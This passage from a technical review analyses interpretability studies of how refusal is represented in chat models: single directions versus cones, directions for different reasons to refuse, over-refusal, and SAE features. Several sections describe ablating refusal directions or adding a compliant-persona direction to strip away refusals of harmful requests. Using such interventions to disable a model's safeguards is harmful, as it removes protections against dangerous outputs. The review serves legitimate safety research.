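The decomposition provides only limited evidence for choosing between one direction, a cone and a subspace. It always gives perpendicular directions, whether or not the model uses those particular ones. It also captures only what the extra training changed in a model that could already refuse plainly harmful requests, so it may overstate the importance of features related to disguised requests.

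Two further studies find that one direction isn't always enough. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports that a cluster of related directions captures refusal better than a single one in several model families. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that one direction matters most in Qwen models but doesn't account for all refusals in the larger ones, and that adding the smaller directions doesn't clearly cause refusal.

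Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence for one dimension in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls it, both by addition and by ablation. Each added dimension should improve control up to that number and make almost no difference beyond it.

One study compared subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions, built from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models. In Qwen, removing three or five dimensions began to make the replies incoherent, so the comparison in that model is weak evidence about whether the extra dimensions contain anything related to refusal.

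A steering dimensionality of one is compatible with a five-dimensional cone. Steering dimensionality is the fewest dimensions needed to control the model, while a cone's dimension is the number of perpendicular directions that each work on their own. The imaginary model that adds two numbers has a two-dimensional cone, but its steering dimensionality is one because the diagonal alone controls it completely.

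Wang and colleagues also found that different ways of extracting a direction gave similar control. They tried the average difference between the pairs, singular value decomposition, and principal component analysis, which subtracts the average difference before looking for variation. All three worked in Qwen, but only the first two worked in Llama. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to depend on what the pairs have in common, which fits the idea of one shared direction. The success of the first two methods is weak evidence for several directions, because they give nearly the same direction whenever the average difference is large compared with the variation around it.

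### From many directions to many mechanisms

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but a cone alone doesn't establish this. In the model that adds up two numbers, infinitely many directions control refusal, even though there is only one decision, based on one total.

The same model would pass the further tests. Removing (1, 0) leaves the second number at 3, so neither direction affects how far the activation extends along the other. Removing one direction lowers the total only to 3, while removing both lowers it to 0, so removing both has the larger effect. Representational independence shows that neither direction leads to the other, but it cannot show whether both feed the same later decision.

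A single direction can also work when a model has two mechanisms. The imaginary model described earlier has separate triggers for weapons and fraud, but the difference-in-means direction passes both tests because it averages the two triggers. The number of directions that work is therefore a poor guide to the number of mechanisms.

A single decision would even produce some of the patterns that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Suppose that later layers read only how far an activation extends along $w$, a direction of length 1, and that harmful requests extend $a$ units along it and harmless ones not at all. Let $r$ be another direction of length 1 that has a cosine of $c$ with $w$. If a harmful activation is simply $a\,w$, removing $r$ changes the reading to

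$$w \cdot \big(a\,w - (r \cdot a\,w)\,r\big) = a\,(1 - c^2)$$

while adding $a$ units of $r$ to a harmless activation raises the reading to $a\,c$. A cone with $N$ perpendicular edges arranged evenly around $w$ has $c = 1/\sqrt{N}$ at each edge. With two dimensions, removing an edge direction takes away 50% of the reading and adding it supplies 71%. With five, the figures are 20% and 45%.

On this account, ablation should become less reliable as a cone gains dimensions, while addition should hold up better, as happened in Qwen 2.5. The account could also explain why, in Du and colleagues' experiments, adding the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model caused refusals but removing it had no effect. Adding a direction whose cosine with $w$ is 0.3 supplies 30% of the reading, while removing it takes away only 9%. Real activations are more complicated, so this shows only that a single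 decision could produce such results.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested more directly whether different directions act through the same later steps. For both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they computed one refusal vector as a difference in means and learned two others by different kinds of training on example replies. The cosines between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

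For each vector, they looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries most of the vector's effect on the reply. They estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the effect and kept those that contributed most. To check a circuit, they steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. For the difference-in-means vector, about a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect.

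The circuits for the three vectors were nearly the same. In each comparison, the larger circuit contained about 90% or more of the smaller one's connections. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

The vectors also remained mostly effective after the researchers set 85 to 96% of the entries to zero, and some of the same entries mattered for all three methods. This suggests how vectors with low cosines can have the same effect. For example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine of only 0.2, but they have the same effect if later layers use only the first entry.

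*C-ΔΘ* (2026) also points to a shared mechanism, reporting that refusals in five categories of harm depend on largely the same part of Llama 3.1 8B. Neither result fully rules out separate mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues applied all three vectors at the same layer and traced only the computation after it, so separate processes in earlier layers would not have appeared in their circuits. They also traced the effect of steering, and an ordinary refusal might use a different circuit. Running the same comparison on representationally independent directions would test the claim of separate mechanisms much more directly.

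Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same example replies, which they had produced by intervening on the difference in means. This is a further reason to expect the directions to converge. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms. Optimisation may also find directions that affect the reply but that the model doesn't normally use.

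There are two replies to this last worry. First, ablation can only remove something already in the activations, so if ablating a direction stops refusals, the activations must already have a component along it. This reply is incomplete, because that component might be the same size on every request, and setting it to zero could disturb later layers. The requirement that harmless replies stay the same makes such a disturbance less likely. Second, the team showed that added text could change the size of the component along one of the independent directions, so the model's inputs can affect it. But they had optimised the text for that purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary requests trigger refusals through that direction.

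Someone who argues for several mechanisms could also accept that they lead to one final decision. The smaller directions that Pan and colleagues found contribute to a dominant one, and Yeo and colleagues found features for particular harms that activate more general refusal features. If a model recognises fraud and violence separately but uses both results in a single decision, it has several mechanisms in its earlier layers and one in its later layers. The evidence fits this arrangement better than it fits either a single mechanism throughout or several that stay separate until the reply.

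A low cosine with the difference in means is therefore even weaker grounds for dismissing an SAE feature. A direction along one edge of a five-dimensional cone has a cosine of only 0.45 with the centre and 0 with the other edges. A feature along that edge could control refusal even if the difference in means lay along another edge.

SAEs also offer a natural way to look for cones, because feature activations are never negative. The combined contribution of a group of features is therefore a positive combination of their decoder directions. Miao and colleagues' refusal subspace allows negative weights, so it is not a cone in this sense, and they tested only one refusal direction within it. A better test would be to take features that each cause refusal when their activations are increased, sample positive combinations of their decoder directions, and check whether those combinations also cause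 refusal.

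## Whether different kinds of refusal share a direction

Most of the evidence so far concerns refusals of harmful requests. Chat models also decline requests that are unclear, beyond their abilities, or that they lack the information to answer, and they sometimes decline harmless requests by mistake. An SAE feature close to the refusal direction might represent refusal in general if all these kinds share that direction, but if each has its own, the feature could match one kind and be largely unrelated to the others.

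*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of requests in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B:

| Reason to decline | Sets |
| --- | --- |
| Harm or content policy | general harm (two sets), hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice |
| Missing ability | tasks the model can't do, such as transcribing audio; questions that treat the model as a person |
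| Unclear request | incomplete requests; requests too ambiguous to answer |
| Over-refusal | XSTest |

The last label is misleading because the direction for that set contrasts XSTest's harmful requests with its harmless ones, which makes it a seventh direction for harm.

The researchers computed a difference in means for each set, using 32 requests from the set and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, with extremes of −0.06 and 0.92. When they drew different requests from the same set, the directions had average cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99. The differences between sets are therefore much too large to be sampling noise.

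The refusal directions fall into two groups. The seven for harmful requests have an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with one another, and the four for missing abilities and unclear requests average 0.64. The average between the two groups is 0.42.

### The effect of a shared baseline

The method could produce a cosine as high as 0.42 from unrelated groups of requests, because ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless requests. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless requests are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the other two gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5. Yet the two kinds of request have nothing in common except that neither is in the harmless group. Any three averages that are equally far apart give the same result.

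XSTest provides a cleaner comparison because its direction is computed using its own harmless requests. That direction has cosines of 0.39 to 0.72 with the other six harm directions, but only −0.06 to 0.24 with the four directions for missing abilities and unclear requests. The directions for different kinds of harmful requests therefore seem to be related, but they may overlap little with the other four.

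Subject matter probably doesn't explain the groups. The researchers had a language model label the topic of every request, and each set covered many of the 18 topics. The style of the source collection is harder to rule out. The four sets for missing abilities and unclear requests all come from the CoCoNot collection, and so does one of the general harm sets. Of the seven harm directions, the one from CoCoNot is closest to the directions for those four sets, with cosines of 0.55 to 0.72.

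### Not knowing and not being allowed

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* avoids the baseline problem by giving each kind of refusal its own harmless controls. It uses 213 groups of four requests that share a topic and have similar wording. For example, a request for someone's phone number could name an invented person, whose number the model can't know, or a real person, whose number it shouldn't reveal. Each of these requests has a control that replaces the target with one the model can safely give information about.

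The researchers subtracted the activations on the controls and averaged the differences, which gave one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. They did this in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where it was highest, the cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. In the original Gemma 2 9B it was 0.71, well above the average of 0.42 between the two groups of directions in the 11-set study of the same model.

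Choosing the best layer raises the figure somewhat, and matching the wording removes many irrelevant differences. But the matching may have made the two kinds of refusal more alike than they usually are. The knowledge requests use the same templates as the safety requests, in categories that include surveillance, fraud and malware. A model may decline to find an invented person's phone number partly because looking up phone numbers raises privacy concerns. Refusals of Kazei's questions about recent albums would be a better example of refusing only for lack of knowledge.

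To measure how much the two directions share, the researchers took the direction halfway between them and found that each had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.95 with it. This adds no new evidence, because if two directions have a cosine of $c$, each has a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

with the direction halfway between them. Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

The researchers also trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Probes trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from their controls with 80 to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on knowledge refusals and tested on safety refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that safety refusals depend more on the part the two kinds share.

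A simpler explanation is that the invented names in the knowledge requests produce an extra signal. Suppose both kinds of refusal share a signal that varies a lot from request to request, while the signal from invented names hardly varies. A probe trained on knowledge refusals would rely mainly on the invented-name signal and would fail on safety refusals, which lack it. A probe trained on safety refusals would have to use the shared signal, so it would work on both kinds. In the study, probes separated knowledge refusals from their controls more accurately (95 to 96%) than safety refusals from theirs (82 to 86%), as this explanation predicts.

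In the last layers, the difference between the two directions promotes words such as "presently" at one end and "illegal" and "privacy" at the other, while their shared component promotes words such as "sorry". The researchers therefore propose that the model first selects refusal and then specifies the reason. But the probes already transferred unequally in early layers, so those layers must contain some information about the kind of request. The model may determine the reason early and express it only in the late layers.

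### Steering along different directions

Directions with low cosine similarity can still have the same effect on behaviour. To test this, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* steers each model along each of the 11 directions separately. The test set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. The researchers report that steering along any of the directions raised both refusal rates together, and they conclude that all the directions turn the same "control knob".

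The main results are weak evidence that different kinds of refusal share a direction, because the researchers steered so strongly that Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones with every direction. Refusal rates this high would hide differences between directions. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen, which refused about 50% of both harmful and harmless requests when steered with it.

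The results for weaker pushes in Gemma are more informative. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates within each group of directions:

| Strength of the push | Harm directions, harmful requests | Harm directions, harmless requests | Other directions, harmful requests | Other directions, harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 93–97% | 21–29% | 89–95% | 20–24% |
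| Second | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| Third | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| Strongest | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

At the second and third strengths, the harm directions cause many more refusals of harmless requests than the other directions do. The researchers acknowledge that the directions can still be told apart at moderate strengths.

Even so, the results fit the idea of a single control fairly well. The third push along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of harmful and 66% of harmless requests. The crime direction produced almost the same rates, 98% and 66%, with the second push, which is half as strong.

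This fits the earlier account of a single decision, in which later layers depend only on an activation's component along one direction, $w$. If one direction has half the cosine with $w$ that another has, it needs twice the strength to have the same effect. However, Gemma already refused nearly all the harmful requests at the weakest strength, so the table can't show whether some directions are better than others at raising refusals of harmful requests alone.

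The weakest row also conflicts with the description of the test set. If the unsteered model refused half of the harmless requests, a slight push towards refusal shouldn't have lowered the refusal rate to between 20% and 29%. The sweep may have used different requests. The directions can still be compared with each other if they were all tested on the same requests, but not with the unsteered model.

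In Llama, the directions may really differ in selectivity under weak pushes. The harm directions raised refusals of harmful requests by 12 to 16 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 4 to 7. The direction for ambiguous requests raised refusals of harmful requests by 5 points and refusals of harmless ones by 8. However, the accuracies listed beside these refusal rates don't match them, so the Llama figures may contain errors.

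### How the models refuse

The directions differ most clearly in the wording of the refusals they produce. When the researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it couldn't understand the question. The direction for missing abilities made it say it had no body. With a harm direction, it called the theft illegal and immoral.

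A language model then classified the reasons given in 25 steered replies for each direction. In Gemma, steering along either direction for missing abilities always produced refusals that cited the model's abilities, and most refusals produced by the harm directions cited safety. The pattern was weaker in the other models. Llama's refusals cited safety most often even when the researchers steered it along the directions for ambiguous requests and for questions that treat the model as a person, probably because all the test requests were harmful.

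The researchers tested whether the directions reflect the reason for refusing or only the topic by rewriting the requests behind a direction, keeping the topic but changing why a model would decline. When they rewrote harmful requests as requests for something the model can't do, the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited missing abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of harmful requests had no such effect. Three rewrites that made safety the reason to refuse raised the number of safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33.

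The figures of 6 and 26 come from the unsteered model. To isolate the effect of rewriting, the researchers would need to compare each new direction with the one from the original requests. The experiment suggests that the topic doesn't determine the style of refusal, but only one of the six changes is large.

### Ablating one kind or a mixture

Ablation gave much less uniform results than steering. The researchers took harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests that each model normally refused, ablated one direction at a time, and counted how many refusals disappeared. They compared the 11 directions with a mixed direction computed from requests in all the sets:

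| Refusals removed | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of the 11 single-set directions | 1% | 20% | 7% |
| Best single-set direction | 14% | 39% | 74% |
| Mixed direction, main results | 81% | 70% | 87% |
| Mixed directions, average in the detailed results | 46% | 38% | 35% |

The researchers conclude from the third row that different refusals share a large common component, which a direction built from a mixture of requests captures and one built from a single set misses. But the detailed results give much lower figures for the mixed directions. The numbers in the third row match those for other directions the researchers tested, and the Qwen number is for a direction built from a single collection, WildGuardMix.

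On the lower figures, mixing still beats the typical single-set direction in all three models, but not the best one in Llama or Qwen. The mixed directions also used a different selection of harmless requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

Other parts of the same study conflict with the poor results for single sets. The researchers say in the text that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminates refusals of harmful requests but leaves roughly 30 to 50% of the refusals for missing abilities and unclear requests. They don't specify which safety direction they used, but it can't be the one from the WildGuardMix set in the table above, because ablating it removed only 2% of refusals in Gemma, 14% in Llama and 13% in Qwen.

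A second direction built from WildGuardMix requests removed 76% of refusals in Gemma. Directions from this collection have an average cosine of 0.98 with one another. If these two directions are that close, ablating either one removes 0.98 squared, or 96%, of the other, so they should have had nearly the same effect. The difference between 2% and 76% is therefore hard to attribute to the kind of refusal. The two selections of requests may differ more than the average cosine suggests, or one of the results may be wrong.

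The failure of most single-set directions also seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that ablating one direction largely stops refusals of harmful requests. A difference in method could explain part of this. Arditi and colleagues tested candidates from many layers and tokens and kept the one that best controlled refusal, whereas the later researchers used one layer and token per model for all 11 sets. A set whose direction failed at that layer and token might have a better direction at a different layer or token.

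The single reading along $w$ would also explain why the directions for missing abilities work better for steering than for ablation, because a direction with low cosine similarity to $w$ changes the reading much more when added than when removed. This doesn't explain the weak effect of the WildGuardMix direction, which the researchers found to be the closest of the 11 to the 2024 refusal direction.

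### Whether the same features are behind every direction

The researchers then used SAEs to explain why different directions have similar effects. For each set, they ranked features by the difference between how often they fired on harmful requests the model refused and on harmless requests it answered, measured at the last template token before the reply. They conclude that all kinds of refusal share a core of features, and that smaller groups of features add the style and subject.

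They first steered with the average decoder direction of the top ten features for each set. Strong steering again made Gemma refuse nearly everything with most sets. At a moderate strength, however, the features for inappropriate topics raised refusals of harmful requests from 50% to 77% and left refusals of harmless ones at 49%. In Llama, the features for crime at the strongest setting made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones. These results fit the idea of a single control for refusal less well than the steering results for Gemma do.

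Next, the researchers rebuilt each direction from its top-ranked features, weighted by how active they were on each request. The average cosine with the original direction was between 0.85 and 0.97 for every set. Galichin and colleagues got only 0.51 from 64 features in Gemma 2 2B, though the models, SAEs and methods all differ. Without a comparison with randomly chosen active features, it is hard to know how much of the match comes from choosing refusal features.

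The high cosines measure how well each direction is reconstructed. The researchers also take them as a sign that the directions use largely the same features, but this doesn't follow. The directions for incomplete requests and XSTest are about 94 degrees apart. Their reconstructions have cosines of 0.85 and 0.97 with them, or angles of about 31 and 14 degrees. If we treat each average as a single vector, the two reconstructions must be at least 94 − 31 − 14 = 49 degrees apart, so they must use different features, or the same features in quite different proportions.

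The main evidence for a shared core is the overlap between lists of features. For each of 11 sets, the researchers took the 1,000 highest-ranked of the SAE's 16,384 features. They report that 878, 893 and 882 features appeared in all 11 lists at the three layers they studied. Yeo and colleagues selected features much more strictly and found at most ten in common.

The counts can't all be right. Any feature in all 11 lists is also in every pair of lists, so each pair must share at least as many features as all 11 do. But the counts for some pairs are only 787, 767 and 731 at the three layers, lower than the counts for all 11.

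Ties could also inflate the overlap. A feature has a difference of zero if it is never active on either group of requests or always active on both. An SAE typically has between 10 and 150 active features at a single token, and many of them will recur across requests because the template is the same. Fewer than 1,000 features may therefore have a positive difference. The rest of the list would then come from features tied at zero, and breaking ties by feature number would select nearly the same ones every time.

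For example, suppose each set has 120 features with a positive difference, and no two sets share any of them. Each list then needs 880 more features to reach 1,000. If most of the dictionary is tied at zero and the program takes the lowest-numbered features first, all 11 lists will share nearly 880 features that have nothing to do with refusal.

This explanation is an inference from the method, and the researchers don't discuss it. They don't say how they broke ties or how many features had positive differences. Fewer features appear in only one list than in the example, so the real sets probably do share some refusal features. Counting the features with positive differences would show whether ties explain the shared core. Renumbering the features at random for each set before ranking them would also show this, because a core that consists of ties would then disappear.

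The labels of the shared features don't settle the question either. GPT-4 labelled one of them "Commissioned public-harm communications" when it saw examples from all the sets, and "Unsupported modality request" when it saw only requests for things the model can't do. The feature may respond to something broader than either label, or the labels may mainly describe the requests GPT-4 saw.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

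The set labelled over-refusal doesn't measure over-refusal, but the same researchers measured it separately. They found an over-refusal direction by comparing harmless requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. Its cosine with the usual direction for refused harmful requests was only about 0.10. Noise explains little of the low cosine, because over-refusal directions from separate samples had an average cosine of 0.77 with one another.

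If over-refusal involves the decision to refuse without any recognition of harm, this result implies that the usual refusal direction is almost entirely about harm. In the earlier formula $r = a\,h + b\,q$, where $h$ represents harm and $q$ the decision to refuse, a cosine of 0.10 between $r$ and $q$ means that $q$ accounts for only 1% of the refusal direction's squared length.

The over-refusal direction may not be a clean measure of $q$, however. It changes a great deal with the requests behind it. The researchers took the two directions from a large collection of requests and compared them with directions from XSTest:

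| Direction from XSTest | Cosine with the harmful-refusal direction | Cosine with the over-refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmless | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The over-refusal direction from XSTest is much closer to the harmful-refusal direction than to the other over-refusal direction. The XSTest estimate uses only 23 refused requests, but noise would tend to lower its cosine similarity to both directions. XSTest's harmless requests are worded to resemble harmful ones, so the model may refuse them partly because it misclassifies them as harmful. Other over-refusals may have different causes. Miao and colleagues report that emotional wording is one.

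Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that over-refusal has no single direction. They studied Llama 3.1 8B on harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about how to make chlorine gas. In the middle layers, activations clustered by task, and the refused requests lay inside their task's cluster, close to requests the model answered. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction.

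They also counted how many principal components were needed to explain 80% of the variance in each group's activations. Over-refused requests needed more components than refused harmful ones. The researchers take this to mean that over-refusal occupies more dimensions, but the measure includes every way the requests differ. A group with more varied texts would need more components even if the model refused every request through one direction. Measuring the variation in the activation differences between refused requests and similar answered ones would be more informative.

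The evidence that over-refusal directions differ between tasks is also limited. All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset come from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. In a larger collection with 12 tasks, the model sometimes refused a text under one instruction and accepted it under another, which supports the claim that the task matters.

Maskey and colleagues ablated the harmful-refusal direction to see whether over-refusals depend on it. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%, and refusals of the harmless tasks fell from 55% to 25%. The researchers emphasise that the ablation removed a larger share of the correct refusals than of the mistaken ones. But it still removed more than half of the mistaken ones, so many over-refusals must depend on something along that direction. Steering each task separately was more selective, eliminating the over-refusals and leaving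 refusals of harmful requests at 30%. That still removed more than half of the correct refusals, so the two kinds aren't fully separate even with this method.

### Persona and refusal

A direction can also affect refusal without representing any kind of refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* studies a direction for a compliant persona, computed from the contrast between instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite. Its cosine with the refusal direction is −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B, which the researchers call approximately orthogonal.

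Adding the persona direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% to 2% in Llama and from 69% to 32% in Qwen. However, 56% of Llama's replies were degenerate (mostly incoherent), so much of its drop in refusals reflects damage to the model.

The researchers then tested whether projecting the persona direction out of the activations would bring the refusals back. Their main result is that doing so restored Llama's refusal rate to 97%. But they removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it. If $x$ is the activation, $\hat{v}$ is the persona direction at length 1, and $s$ is the size of the push, the result is

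$$(x + s\hat{v}) - \big((x + s\hat{v}) \cdot \hat{v}\big)\,\hat{v} = x - (x \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

The push $s$ is gone, so the test mostly undoes the intervention. Removing the direction two layers later is more informative because the layers in between have already processed the push. This restored refusals to 86% in Llama and 76% in Qwen, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing the direction four layers after the push restored refusals only partially in Llama (50%) and slightly in Qwen (38%), presumably because later layers had already used the persona direction.

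Adding the refusal direction back also worked better after the persona push than before it. In Llama, adding it before the push left refusals at 3%, while adding it after raised them to between 43% and 66%. The researchers conclude that the persona direction acts after the model has computed whether to refuse, and stops it from expressing the refusal. The result of adding it before the push is hard to interpret because the replies contained almost no refusal phrases and almost no useful harmful content. The two pushes together may have disrupted the model, and the researchers suspect a separate failure in that test.

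They also argue that the persona direction can't work by directly cancelling the refusal direction, because the two are far from opposite. Whether that follows depends on the size of the push. Suppose harmful requests lie 10 units further along the refusal direction than harmless ones. A push of 30 units along a direction with a cosine of −0.18 moves the activation back along the refusal direction by 5.4 units, and one with a cosine of −0.28 moves it back by 8.4, most of the 10-unit gap. To rule out cancellation, they could add only the part of the persona direction that is perpendicular to the refusal direction and see whether refusals still fall.

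Either explanation matters when searching for SAE features. A compliance feature with a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction could still strongly suppress refusals when it is very active, and ranking features by signed or absolute cosine could miss it.
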